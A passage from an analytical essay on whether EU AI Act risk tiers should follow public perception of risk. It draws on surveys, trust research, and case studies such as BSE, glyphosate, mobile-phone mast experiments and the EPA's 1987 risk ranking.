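Both rules use the same test and the same statistics. The first almost eliminates the risk that a company with good software will be wrongly restricted, but it gives bad software nearly an even chance of approval. The second protects students and puts the risk on the company. Statistics can't determine which rule is better, and students have at least as strong a claim to a say in the choice as the statistician or the company. A larger test would reduce both kinds of error, so paying for 5,000 essays may resolve part of the disagreement.

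But the argument depends on a clearer division between producers and the public than actually exists. If a regulator wrongly restricts an accurate AI scan reader, the company loses sales, but patients also lose earlier diagnoses. Shrader-Frechette's case also doesn't justify replacing testing with polls, since someone still has to count the grader's errors. She wanted governments to commission several assessments based on different ethical assumptions and let affected people debate them.

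### Minimum duties for every AI system

Lima and colleagues suggest that people may want horizontal rules, meaning minimum standards that apply to all AI systems. They base this on the flat ratings in their survey and on the importance that participants gave the Act's requirements in every tier. They also cite legal scholars who criticise the Act for lacking such a minimum.

Their model is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Almost every organisation that processes personal data must have a legal basis, collect no more than it needs and keep the data secure. Risk determines how much more it must do. A dentist's appointment list and a national patient database both fall under the regulation, but only the database is likely to need a formal impact assessment. Under the AI Act, by contrast, risk largely determines whether a system faces any mandatory requirements.

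A similar design for AI might require the maker of a book summariser to test its accuracy, tell users that the summary comes from a machine and fix serious faults that they report. The maker of an exam grader would have those duties plus the current high-risk ones. This would matter most for systems that the lists miss. Lima and colleagues point out that the Act exempts listed systems that pose little risk but has no equivalent rule to bring in unlisted systems that pose a lot. Under a common minimum, the maker of such an unlisted system would at least have some duties while lawmakers decided whether to list it.

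The change would be smaller than it sounds, because other laws already cover many of these systems. A summariser that handles personal data falls under the GDPR, and consumer and product safety law cover many other cases. The AI Act's original text also required providers and deployers in every tier to make sure their staff understood AI well enough. But most systems are in the bottom tier, so even small duties add up. If they cost €200 per system, the total for a million systems would be €200 million. If those systems do almost no harm, this spending would be like Happyville's spending on a plant to clean harmless water.

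Lima and colleagues also say that people who reject a ban may still want a system off the market until it meets certain requirements. Minimum duties could satisfy them only if regulators also kept non-compliant products off the market.

### A common floor, or no clear view of the differences

The level of risk people perceive may not match their support for rules, so similar risk ratings alone do not justify minimum duties. The argument for those duties has to rest on what participants thought of them.

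Those answers fit the GDPR model only partly. Someone who wanted that model would think disclosure important for every system, but would think risk management much more important for an exam grader than for a summariser. On average, participants hardly made that distinction. Taken literally, their answers favour nearly the same duties for every system. That is stricter than the GDPR's approach, and few people would defend it for a film recommender. Participants may not have clearly understood how the systems differ.

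Lima and colleagues accept that the public may misjudge AI's risks. For that case they suggest a different response, which is to teach people more about AI and design systems that convey their risks accurately. They also warn that people may avoid AI that the law considers harmless and be fairly open to AI that it bans. A common minimum for all AI systems wouldn't correct either mistake, because it wouldn't help people tell the systems apart.

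The averages fit both explanations. On the liberty scale, the average gap between prohibited and minimal-risk systems was about two thirds of a point. Every participant might see a gap of about that size, which would mean the public sees AI as fairly uniform. But the average would be the same if one participant in six saw a gap of four points, roughly what the Act implies, and the other five saw none. In that case, a minority broadly agrees with the Act and the rest may not know enough to say. The researchers have put their data online, and each participant rated four systems, so somebody could look for such a minority among those who rated systems from different tiers.

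Some people do see differences. The Germans who gave almost identical scores to AI legal advice and AI mediation had different worries about each. Common duties would suit people who see such differences but want basic protection everywhere. A survey could identify them by asking respondents to choose between three options, with the cost of each stated: equal duties for all systems, basic duties with additions for riskier systems, and no duties for minor uses.

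If people can't tell a careful chatbot from a careless one, they can't protect themselves by choosing well, and that could even be a reason for minimum duties. Hygiene rules similarly cover every restaurant, including the clean ones, because diners can't inspect the kitchens. But this argument depends on evidence that careless low-tier systems harm people and that the duties would prevent some of that harm, and ratings of perceived risk can't provide that evidence.

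## The view that perception matters for trust, and the cases behind it

The third view in this debate is that even a mistaken public perception of risk matters, because people whose worries officials dismiss may stop reporting faults, contesting bad decisions and heeding official warnings. AI rules work better when people do these things. Supporters of this view say regulators need not change the risk tiers but should assess risks openly, by publishing their evidence, admitting what they don't know, letting affected people question the assessment, and explaining the result.

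Dismissing a worry may do harm years later, in a different case. Suppose a regulator refuses to discuss fears about a harmless chatbot, and later has to tell 100,000 users of a medical chatbot to stop using it because of a dangerous fault. If 80 per cent would have followed the warning before that refusal but only 70 per cent do now, 10,000 more people keep using the faulty system. Whether dismissing a worry lowers compliance by ten points, or at all, is an empirical question.

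*Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, is one of the best-known statements of this view. The committee wanted analysis and public deliberation to alternate, with affected people helping to decide what the scientists should study. Otherwise, an assessment can be technically sound and still miss what people want to know. For example, tests of an exam grader's average accuracy won't help a parent who wants to know how to appeal against a mark. The committee did not promise that this process would end in agreement.

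In *Risk Management in Post-Trust Societies* (2005), Ragnar Löfstedt, a risk researcher at King's College London, divides trust in a regulator into beliefs about its fairness, competence and efficiency. He argues that public deliberation helps most when people think the regulator is biased. If they think it is incompetent, better experts may help more, and if they already trust it, a long consultation may waste money.

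### Acceptable, trustworthy and trusted

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) applies research on trust to the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. The Commission wanted people to trust AI so that they would use it more. But its proposal treated AI as trustworthy if its risks were "acceptable", and left most judgements of acceptability to the companies developing the AI. The final Act still requires the provider of a high-risk system to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

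Laux and colleagues object that this treats acceptable risk, trustworthiness and trust as the same thing. The maker of an automated exam grader may find it acceptable to wrongly fail one student in 500, but whether the grader deserves trust also depends on how the school handles appeals over the years. Parents may also be wrong to trust or distrust it. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* interprets the Act more favorably, with the risk classes and the CE mark on high-risk systems substituting for checks that people can't make themselves. *Beyond trustworthy AI* points out that the Act sets no explicit policy goal for human trust.

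People who trust the institutions that manage a risk tend to find the risk more acceptable, but Laux and colleagues note that either attitude could cause the other. Trust in a regulator may make people accept a technology, or people who dislike the technology may distrust whoever permits it, in which case better procedure would change little. When they reviewed 541 papers on AI and trust in the public sector, they found only nine empirical ones that addressed what makes citizens trust public institutions that use AI, and they report that none had EU citizens as participants.

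The results showed fairly consistently that people trust AI more when a human stays involved. Trust could rise even if the human has little influence. For example, if a school had a teacher approve 300 AI marks an hour, parents might trust the marks more even though they were no better. Laux and colleagues therefore want impartial bodies to do the checking, and they worry about auditors who depend on fees from the companies they audit.

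They don't defend the existing tiers. In one study they cite, Japanese respondents trusted a government chatbot less on parenting than on sorting waste, although the proposal would have classed neither use as high-risk. But their main argument, about who judges a risk and who checks that judgement, would apply wherever lawmakers drew the lines between tiers.

### BSE and the campaign of reassurance

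Supporters of this view most often cite bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. It spread through British herds from the 1980s because farmers fed cattle the processed remains of other animals. The government took precautions, including a 1989 ban on the riskiest offal in human food, but kept telling people that beef was safe. The chief medical officer did so in 1993 and 1995. The Telegraph reported that the official inquiry later criticised these statements for implying that people could not catch the disease from cattle. According to BBC News' *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000), Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, said there was "no conceivable risk from beef" and later expressed regret for it. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected humans, causing a fatal brain disease called variant CJD.

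Lord Phillips, a judge, led an inquiry that began in January 1998 and reported in October 2000. By then, according to the BSE Inquiry's *Volume 1 Findings and Conclusions* (2000), more than 80 people had died or were thought to be dying. The inquiry found that the government had not lied. Ministers believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent an alarmist overreaction. But the inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake and said the public felt betrayed when the news came.

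It also found that officials had not explained the possible danger to humans to the people carrying out the precautions. Many of these people believed that BSE did not threaten human life, so they applied the rules less rigorously. This is a reason to explain risks whether or not doing so affects trust. Similarly, a teacher who is told only that grading software is safe has little reason to check its marks carefully.

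Polls from the following years show considerable distrust. Farmers Weekly's *Government not trusted on food safety* (February 1999) reported a MORI poll for the Cabinet Office in which most people did not trust the government to tell the truth about food safety, and 54 per cent were concerned about BSE. Yet 86 per cent had confidence in the food they ate. In a 2001 survey of 473 people in two English towns, three-quarters said the public was not consulted enough, according to Times Higher Education's *Ministers mistrusted on health and science* (2001).

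The government's main institutional response was the Food Standards Agency, which took over food safety in April 2000, operated at arm's length from ministers and held its board meetings in public. That October, one risk researcher thought that regaining public confidence in government statements on food could take decades (The Telegraph, 2000). The agency itself gained many consumers' trust much sooner. In a survey published in February 2002, 71 per cent of consumers had heard of the agency and about 80 per cent of those trusted it, or roughly 57 per cent of all consumers (Hansard, 2002). This trust didn't obviously extend to ministers. In April 2001, *Blair fails to convince on food safety* reported that about three-quarters of the public did not trust the government on food safety (Hall and Addley, 2001).

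These figures can't show that trust rose, though they are often taken as proof that openness restored it, because the agriculture ministry, previously responsible for food safety, carried out no comparable surveys before 2000. Concern about BSE did fall, from 61 per cent in 2000 to 45 per cent in 2002, according to Just Food's *UK consumer concern over food safety declines*. But deaths from variant CJD peaked in 2000 and then declined, which would have calmed people under any agency. Concern about genetically modified food also fell, from 43 to 36 per cent, so part of the change may have had nothing to do with BSE.

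Trust in the Food Standards Agency has since stayed high on one measure. In the agency's *Food and You 2* (2026), which surveyed 5,898 adults in mid-2025, 79 per cent of those who knew something about the agency trusted it to do its job. The agency's separate *Consumer Insights Tracker* (2026) put the figure between 60 and 64 per cent in spring 2026. General politics also matters. The agency's *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System* describes a drop in trust between late 2022 and mid-2023 that coincided with falling trust in government as a whole.

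A bigger difficulty for the view is that the worried public was right about BSE. The case shows what happened when officials played down a real danger, but the view also covers mistaken worries. Its supporters can answer that officials seldom know at the time which worries are mistaken. Phillips drew a similar lesson and, The Independent reported, wanted expert committees to stop softening their assessments for fear of alarming people. If ministers had said in 1990 that beef was probably safe but nobody could be sure, the news in 1996 would have been just as bad but perhaps less of a betrayal.

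Still, people may have lost trust mainly because others died, not because of what ministers had told them. *BSE eroded faith in MPs* (Goddard, 1998) reported a survey of students by the psychologist Neil Coulson, who found that the most important quality in a source of information was having been right before. If that is true more widely, even a candid regulator will lose trust if it gets a risk wrong.

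### A million signatures against glyphosate

Glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, is a better test case for a disputed worry because EU officials never accepted the public's main demand. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". IARC's categories reflect how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how many cancers it causes at the doses people encounter. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in the top category, although smoking kills far more people. Many readers still took "probably carcinogenic" as a measure of the danger from traces of weedkiller in their bread.

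That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in humans, and in 2017 the EU's chemicals agency also declined to classify it as a carcinogen. Both agencies disagreed with IARC about the hazard itself, so the common explanation that IARC assessed the hazard and the EU assessed the risk is only partly right. IARC used publicly available studies, including some on the weedkillers as sold, while the EU assessors concentrated on glyphosate itself and also relied on unpublished studies that manufacturers had paid for. Because the public could not read some of the studies behind the approval, people who distrusted it had not necessarily misunderstood IARC's classification.

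In 2017 a European citizens' initiative collected about 1.07 million signatures. The Commission must answer any such petition that attracts a million valid signatures. The initiative asked for a ban on glyphosate, for approvals to rest on published studies commissioned by public authorities, and for binding targets to reduce pesticide use. The signatories were about 0.2 per cent of the EU's population, so their number is better evidence of organisation than of average opinion. In December 2017 the Commission refused the ban, renewed the approval for five years and promised a law on transparency.

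The resulting regulation, adopted in 2019, has applied since March 2021. Companies must now notify EFSA when they commission a study for an application, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result. EFSA publishes the studies it receives, except for confidential parts, and lets the public comment on them. In exceptional cases the Commission can order a study to check disputed findings. Companies still pay for most of the research. The approval stayed in place, and in 2023 the Commission renewed it for another ten years.

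This is close to what the view recommends, since the procedure changed but the legal status of glyphosate did not. Eurobarometer surveys for EFSA also fit the view fairly well, as they suggest that trust can grow while people remain as worried as before. About four in ten Europeans named pesticide residues as a concern in both 2019 and 2022, while the share who trusted EU institutions for information on food risks rose from just under 60 per cent to about two-thirds.

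But trust in the EU in general also rose over those years, which included the pandemic, and probably few respondents had heard of a regulation that had applied for only a year. The earlier distrust also has other possible explanations. American lawsuits had revealed internal documents about the manufacturer's influence on published research, and in March 2019 an EU court ruled that EFSA had been wrong to withhold studies on glyphosate. People may have reacted more to secrecy and industry influence than to a disagreement about cancer. If so, openness would still be a sensible remedy, but the case would provide little evidence about whether the disagreement itself reduced trust.

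### When precautions alarm people

Experiments on mobile phones and their masts support the opposite conclusion. Scientists have not established that radio waves from phones or masts cause harm below the official limits, but IARC lists the waves from phones as a possible carcinogen. Many authorities have responded to these differing assessments by recommending precautions (Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues, 2018, *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*).

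In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) tested whether such precautions reassure people. In October 2003 they gave 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck a short text about the debate over "electrosmog", which included an expert commission's view that existing limits protected the public. Some participants also read about a precaution, such as keeping masts away from schools or Switzerland's use of limits ten times stricter in places where people spend a lot of time. Participants who read about a precaution felt more threatened than those who read only the basic text.

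In March 2004 the researchers repeated the test with 84 people and a different precaution, public participation. Participants who read that many local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts go had less trust that the public's health was protected. The published statistics imply a drop of about half a standard deviation, though with so small a sample the true figure could plausibly be below 0.1 or above 0.9. This is some evidence against a view that recommends participation, but the people in the study only read a sentence about it. Residents who had questioned the engineers and got a mast moved might feel differently.

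Some texts in both experiments included a sentence saying that scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether protection was sufficient. The sentence had no detectable effect on perceived threat or trust, so regulators may be able to admit uncertainty without raising much alarm or losing much trust. But Wiedemann and Schütz suspect that the sentence may have been too weak.

Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann (2019), in *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies*, pooled the experiments on precautionary messages and found that the messages raised perceived risk by 0.16 standard deviations for phones and 0.17 for masts. These effects are small. There is only about a 55 per cent chance that a random person who has read about precautions will be more worried about masts than a random person who hasn't.

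Larger samples from the general population have mostly shown even less of an effect. *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?* (Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft, 2016) failed to reproduce the effect in Australia. *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025) found just one increase, in Germany. *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2026) tested it again in Germany and Greece.

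| Study | Participants | Precaution described | Perceived risk | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wiedemann and Schütz, 2003 test | 246 in Austria | Lower exposure, siting rules or stricter limits | Higher | Not tested |
| Wiedemann and Schütz, 2004 test | 84 in Austria | Residents' say in siting | No detectable change | Lower |
| Boehmert and colleagues | 1,717 in Australia | Advice on using phones | No detectable change | Not tested |
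| Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues | 1,448 in Germany and Greece | Advice on using phones | One measure higher, in Germany only | No detectable change |
| Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues | 2,169 in Germany and Greece | Advice on using phones | Higher only for phone use without precautions | No detectable change |

The difference may be due to the precautions as much as to the samples. The early experiments described measures that authorities take, while the later ones described what people can do themselves, such as using a headset. Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues suggest that personal advice gives people a sense of control, whereas official limits may make them feel dependent on others' decisions. In their study, people who read the advice felt more able to protect themselves.

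Longer explanations did not reassure people. Some participants in the 2026 study also read about the difference between prevention, which deals with known harms, and precaution, which deals with unproven ones. Average worry on a scale from 1 to 7 was 3.31 after the basic text, 3.44 with the advice and 3.61 with both advice and explanation. Only the difference between 3.31 and 3.61 was statistically significant, so it isn't clear that the explanation itself added to the worry. In Australia, telling people how well the precautions worked made phones seem more dangerous to use without them.

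Greek participants averaged 4.30 for worry and Germans 2.55, a gap nearly six times as large as any effect of the texts. Part of the gap may reflect how people in each country use rating scales, but a short text probably does little to change an attitude built up over years. The alarm may also be shallow. When Boehmert and colleagues seated 137 people in front of a fake wireless router, those who had read about precautions reported no more symptoms than the others.

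### What a new AI tier would signal

An AI risk tier is more like a rule about where masts can go than advice to use a headset, because officials impose it and users have no part in it. The older, more worrying results are therefore more relevant to AI, although they come from small samples and none of these experiments concerned AI.

If the EU moved companion chatbots into the high-risk tier, some users would probably conclude that officials had found a problem with the chatbots. That would be useful if the chatbots do harm people, just as smoking warnings are meant to raise perceived risk. But if lawmakers moved the chatbots only to calm the public, with no evidence of harm, they might increase the worry they wanted to reduce. The Austrian survey also suggests that the move would hardly reassure the most worried people. These results favour leaving a tier unchanged when the only reason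 to change it is a mistaken fear.

The name "high-risk" could mislead people, as IARC's category did. An AI exam grader that passes every check is still "high-risk", and parents may conclude that it is dangerous and that an unlabelled AI homework tutor is safe. Officials could test this cheaply by showing people the labels and asking what they think the labels mean.

The phone experiments also suggest that any notice should be short and practical. A line telling students how to have a teacher re-mark their exam would probably do more good than a paragraph on how the Act sorts systems. The regulator can still publish its full reasoning for journalists, researchers and anyone else who wants to check it.

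Openness can lower trust. Laux and colleagues cite Britain's annual reports to Parliament on animal experiments, which seem to have increased public mistrust of scientists and drug companies. If a regulator publishes a grader's error rates and they are high, parents have good reason to trust the grader less. A regulator that judged openness only by its effect on trust would have an incentive to publish the good results and keep quiet about the rest, much as British ministers did with beef.

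### How far people trust those who regulate AI

There is little direct evidence on trust in AI regulators. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* reports a Forsa survey of 1,001 people in which 45 per cent had little trust in German and European policy to limit the harms of AI through laws, and 23 per cent had none. The TÜV Association commissioned the survey and used the result to call for quick implementation of the Act. It represents testing and certification companies, which could gain business from AI testing.

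If 68 per cent lacked trust and 72 per cent had never heard of the Act, at least 40 per cent must have been in both groups. So at least 59 per cent of those who lacked trust (40 out of 68) did not know the law existed, and disagreement with its tiers can't be why they lacked trust. The Decoder interprets the result as general distrust of political decisions, which seems right for most of those who lacked trust.

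Answers to other survey questions are more positive. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Many respondents lived outside the EU, and few will have had a particular risk tier in mind.

Like the old British ministry, AI authorities risk making controversial decisions without first measuring how much people trust them. Nobody could then tell whether those decisions reduced trust. The main high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027, so there is still time to collect a baseline.

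### Separating disagreement from its rivals

The food cases don't show whether disagreement itself lowers trust, because BSE also killed people and the glyphosate dispute also involved secret studies. An experiment could separate these influences. Participants would rate an AI system and then learn how an invented regulator had classified it. Researchers would randomly vary whether the classification matched the participant's own rating, and whether the regulator only announced it or also explained it and answered objections. Participants would then say how much they trusted the regulator and whether they would follow its warning about another product.

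The competing explanations predict different results, compared with participants whose rating the regulator shares:

| What lowers trust | Regulator disagrees and only announces | Regulator disagrees and explains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement itself | Trust falls | Trust falls |
| Dismissal of people's concerns | Trust falls | Trust holds |
| General attitudes to AI or government | Trust holds | Trust holds |

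Only the middle row fully supports the view that regulators can keep their tiers and protect trust through procedure. If the top row is right, explanation isn't enough, and regulators have to choose between following assessed harm and keeping the public's confidence.

If explaining a decision changes the effect of disagreement by 0.17 standard deviations, as small as the effects in the phone studies, the experiment would need about 4,350 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that change. It would also measure only how people react to an invented regulator over a few minutes.

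Repeated interviews with the same people would come closer to real life. Researchers could ask them to rate several AI systems before the Commission decides whether to add a use to the high-risk list, and measure their trust in the AI authority, the food authority and the government before and after the decision. If people who disagree with the decision lose trust only in the AI authority, the disagreement is the likely cause, although some may be reacting to how the Commission handled the decision. If their trust in all three falls together, AI tiers probably contributed little to the decline.

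## Whether public rankings of risk track actual harm

The three views disagree first about whether people usually rank risks in about the right order. If they do, the view that tiers should follow assessed harm loses its main argument against using surveys. If they usually get the order wrong, tiers based on surveys would leave people less safe. Testing this requires records of how much harm each risk causes, which are good for causes of death but poor for AI.

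### Right order, wrong distances

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people to judge how common 41 causes of death were in the United States. In some experiments participants picked the more common of two causes, and in others they were told the yearly deaths from one cause, such as roughly 50,000 from motor vehicle accidents, and estimated the rest. The researchers compared the answers with public health statistics.

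People generally gave higher estimates for causes that killed more people. But they overestimated rare causes, such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated common ones, such as diabetes and heart disease. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. They also thought murder killed about as many people as stroke, when stroke killed about 11 times as many. The researchers attributed such errors partly to how vivid a kind of death is and how often people hear about it. Warning participants about the bias did not help them correct it.

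The two kinds of error affect risk tiers differently. If people shrink every difference, so that a cause that kills 100 times as many people as another seems to kill only ten times as many, the order of the causes stays the same. A regulator could still use that order to decide which of two systems belongs in the higher tier. People make this error when they are unsure of the numbers and pull each guess towards a middling figure, even if they have no special fear of rare events. The mistake about murder and stroke is worse because it hides a large difference, and a slightly bigger mistake would reverse their order.

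The overall level of people's estimates is even less reliable than the distances between them. Participants told that about 1,000 people a year died from electrocution gave lower estimates for most causes of death than participants told the number of road deaths. The middling scores that nearly every AI system received in the four-country survey are therefore weak evidence of how much harm people expect.

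The League of Women Voters' ranking of nuclear power showed that people can dread a hazard without expecting it to kill many people in an average year. To test accuracy fairly, researchers therefore have to ask people how much harm they expect rather than how risky they think something is.

### How much better experts judge

The experts who ranked the same hazards as the League followed the death figures more closely, but there were only 15 of them, from fields including law, geography and biochemistry. In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, or more accurately. Hardly any of this research had checked either group's answers against recorded harm. In some studies, the experts and the public also differed in sex, age or education, which can affect how people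 perceive risk.

Wright and Rowe then published a better test with Fergus Bolger in 2002. They compared students with life insurance underwriters, whose job is to judge how likely people are to die. The underwriters did slightly better on several measures. Both groups put causes of death in roughly the right order, and both underestimated how much more common some causes were than others.

The shortage of good studies suggests that an expert who answers a questionnaire from memory has a smaller advantage than people often assume, though it doesn't show that experts are no better than anyone else. Regulators can instead spend a year collecting data, as one American agency did in the 1980s.

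### Seventy-five officials and 31 problems

In 1986 Lee Thomas, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked about 75 of its managers and experts to compare the problems the agency might tackle. The resulting report, *Unfinished Business* (1987), was the first attempt by a federal agency to rank a whole set of environmental dangers.

*Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987) describes how the staff divided the field into 31 problems, mostly along the lines of existing programmes. They assessed four kinds of risk separately and didn't try to add them together: cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, and losses such as damaged materials and poor visibility. They didn't consider whether anyone could reduce a risk at reasonable cost, whether people had chosen it, or what benefits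 came with it. They counted only the risk that remained under existing controls.

In EPA Journal (1987), Frederick Allen compared the results of the EPA's study with opinion polls. The table shows the problems on which he found the largest differences. Its levels of public concern are those that RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter, reported from the study.

| Problem | Risk as EPA staff ranked it | Public concern |
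| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous waste | Medium or low | High |
| Chemical plant accidents | Medium or low | High |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | Relatively high | Medium |
| Pesticides | Relatively high | Medium |
| Indoor air pollution | Relatively high | Low |
| Consumer products | Relatively high | Low |
| Global warming | Relatively high | Low |

EPA staff concluded that the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to their own estimates of risk. Public concern had led Congress to pass the laws that determined most of what the agency did. Clarke reports in *Comparative Risk* that 70 per cent of the EPA's $6 billion budget for 1990 still went to building sewage treatment plants and cleaning up abandoned waste sites.

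The staff recognised global warming as a serious danger well before most of the public did. But for most risks on the list, the comparison shows only how far the public differed from the staff, who could also be wrong. According to Allen, every expert was surprised by at least some of the findings. They had evidently not learned from years of work on one programme how its risks compared with the rest.

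The public and the staff had also answered different questions. The staff ranked each kind of risk separately, while pollsters asked how serious a problem was overall. In *Setting Environmental Priorities*, a 1991 issue of EPA Journal, Thomas Miller and Edward Keller of the Roper polling organisation reported that nearly three-quarters of Americans saw protecting people's health as the main reason to protect the environment, while only a fifth chose preserving natural places. People with those priorities could rank global warming below a local waste dump and still be right about what warming does to forests.

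Wording also affected people's answers. When Roper asked about "solid waste created by people's litter and trash", 51 per cent called it very serious, compared with 31 per cent of another sample asked about "non-hazardous waste sites such as trash from households and industry". Similarly, the word "hazardous" probably helped put hazardous waste at the top of the public's list.

News coverage moved public opinion closer to expert ratings on some risks and further from them on others. The share of Americans who called oil spills a very serious problem rose from 38 per cent in 1988 to 60 per cent in 1990, after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. Scientists advising the EPA rated oil spills a relatively low risk to nature because ecosystems usually recover from them. Over the same two years, concern about the ozone layer rose from 47 to 60 per cent and concern about the greenhouse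 effect from 33 to 48 per cent, and the same scientists rated both as high risks.

### A second ranking and its limits

William Reilly, who took over the EPA in 1989, asked its outside scientific advisers to check the staff's work. The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990) came from a committee of 39 people from universities, state governments, industry and campaign groups. The committee found good support for rating four health problems high: outdoor air pollution, workers' exposure to chemicals, indoor pollution and contaminated drinking water. For risks to nature, it put climate change, ozone loss, habitat destruction and species loss in the top group. The last two were missing from the staff's original list of 31 problems because the staff had built it around the agency's programmes.

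The committee was much less confident about the ranking as a whole. Its health experts doubted that anyone could rank health risks accurately with the data then available. Nancy Kim, a New York State health official, said in EPA Journal in 1991 that industry used about 70,000 chemicals, but fewer than 10,000 had any data on health effects, and only about 100 had direct data from humans.

Adam Finkel, a risk researcher, showed in the same issue how uncertain a single comparison can be. The biochemist Bruce Ames had calculated that a daily portion of peanut butter, which can contain a natural mould toxin, carried 18 times the cancer risk of a daily portion of juice from sprayed apples. Finkel estimated, with 90 per cent confidence, only that the peanut butter was between 300 times more dangerous and 30 times less dangerous than the juice. He put the chance that the juice was the greater risk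 at one in three, so someone who feared it more could have been right despite disagreeing with Ames's figure.

A public committee in Vermont reached conclusions similar to those of EPA experts. *Comparative Risk Projects* (Konisky, 1999) reports that the committee ranked indoor air pollution as the greatest risk to human health and put hazardous and radioactive waste eighth on a scale of ten. Experts at the EPA's office for the Pacific Northwest also put indoor air in their top group and waste sites in their lower ones. This suggests that some of the difference between public and expert rankings comes from how much time and information people have. However, the committee included scientists, politicians and representatives of business and environmental groups, so its ranking doesn't show what a random sample of residents would have decided.

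### What happened to the money

Konisky reports no immediate change in how the EPA divided its resources after the 1987 ranking, and Al Alm, a former deputy head of the agency, wrote that the ranking had limited effect on the agency's priorities. Congress still set most of the EPA's tasks by law.

Under Reilly, each EPA office had to use comparisons of risk in setting its priorities and write a four-year plan. In 1991 his deputy, Henry Habicht, said that this planning had guided the budget request for 1992. Senator Joseph Lieberman was unimpressed because the request contained only $4 million for a strategy on lead, which he considered the most significant environmental risk to American children.

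The clearest transfer of money followed a project in Washington State, where officials from 19 agencies and a public advisory committee ranked 23 threats. The state's ecology department then moved $6.8 million from lower risks to higher ones. In 1993 a new director dismantled the planning staff behind the project. Clarke reports that similar setbacks in other states led even some supporters to wonder how long such rankings would last.

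### When a low risk is the result of regulation

A risk can rank low because regulation already keeps it low. The EPA's staff acknowledged this in 1987, according to RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News. They wrote that the agency's focus on many low-risk problems was "not necessarily inappropriate", since its attention might have kept some of those risks low.

Suppose a chemical plant would cause 1,000 illnesses a year without controls but causes 10 with them, while an unregulated household product causes 100. A ranking of remaining risk puts the household product first, which is useful for deciding where to add effort. But a government that dropped the plant's controls because of this ranking would cause 990 more illnesses a year.

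Among the contrasts in the EPA's list, the objection is plausible for chemical plants, which have long operated under safety rules. It is weaker for abandoned waste sites. Congress created the clean-up programme only in 1980, and Alm described it as still in its early stages a decade later, so clean-up work can't explain much of the staff's low ranking of those sites.

AI tiers need a different measure from the EPA's. Lawmakers have to know how much harm a system would do without the duties a tier imposes, and how much of that harm the duties would prevent. Surveys and accident records mostly reflect the harm that remains under existing rules. If AI exam graders rarely cause harm in 2030, the public may reasonably stop worrying about them, but the high-risk requirements may be why the harm is rare.

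### How experts and the public differ on AI

In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Philipp Brauner and colleagues compared how about 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts judged 71 scenarios, in areas from health care and art to warfare. Participants rated how likely, risky and useful each scenario was, and whether it was good or bad overall. On average, the experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did.

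These averages don't show whether the two groups rank the scenarios differently. If the public rated every scenario one point riskier than the experts did, a lawmaker could use either group's ranking, and the dispute would be about where to draw the line between tiers.

Brauner and colleagues also found that, when judging whether a scenario was good overall, the public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, while experts gave it about a third as much. If a system's overall score is its benefit minus its weighted risk, this difference alone can lead the two groups to rank two systems in opposite orders, even when they agree on each system's risks and benefits.

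| Invented system | Benefit | Risk | Overall score, public | Overall score, experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 3 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Q | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.50 |

The public prefers Q and the experts prefer P, although neither group has made a factual mistake. Teaching the public more about the two systems wouldn't remove this disagreement. Regulators should therefore compare rankings of risk alone before concluding from an overall score that the public has misjudged a danger.

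The experts' lower ratings of risk don't show that the public exaggerates it. People who develop AI know more about how it works, but they may know little about what happens to a family when a welfare program wrongly stops its payments. Having careers in the field may also influence their ratings. Rowe and Wright's criticism of older studies may apply here too, since AI researchers are probably more often male and more highly educated than the public.

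Even a high rank correlation between experts and the public would not show which group is more accurate. Suppose each group's ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with actual harm, and their errors are unrelated. The correlation between the two groups would then be 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. It would also be 0.64 if either group were perfectly accurate and the other's ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with actual harm. Only a separate measure of harm can distinguish these cases.

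More careful surveys of experts help only partly. In a Delphi study, experts rate a set of risks, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then rate the risks again. In a 2026 Delphi study, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. Repeated rounds can correct misunderstandings and produce a more stable ranking to compare with the public's. But if the experts share a blind spot, seeing one another's answers may only make them more confident.

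### What could serve as the measure of truth

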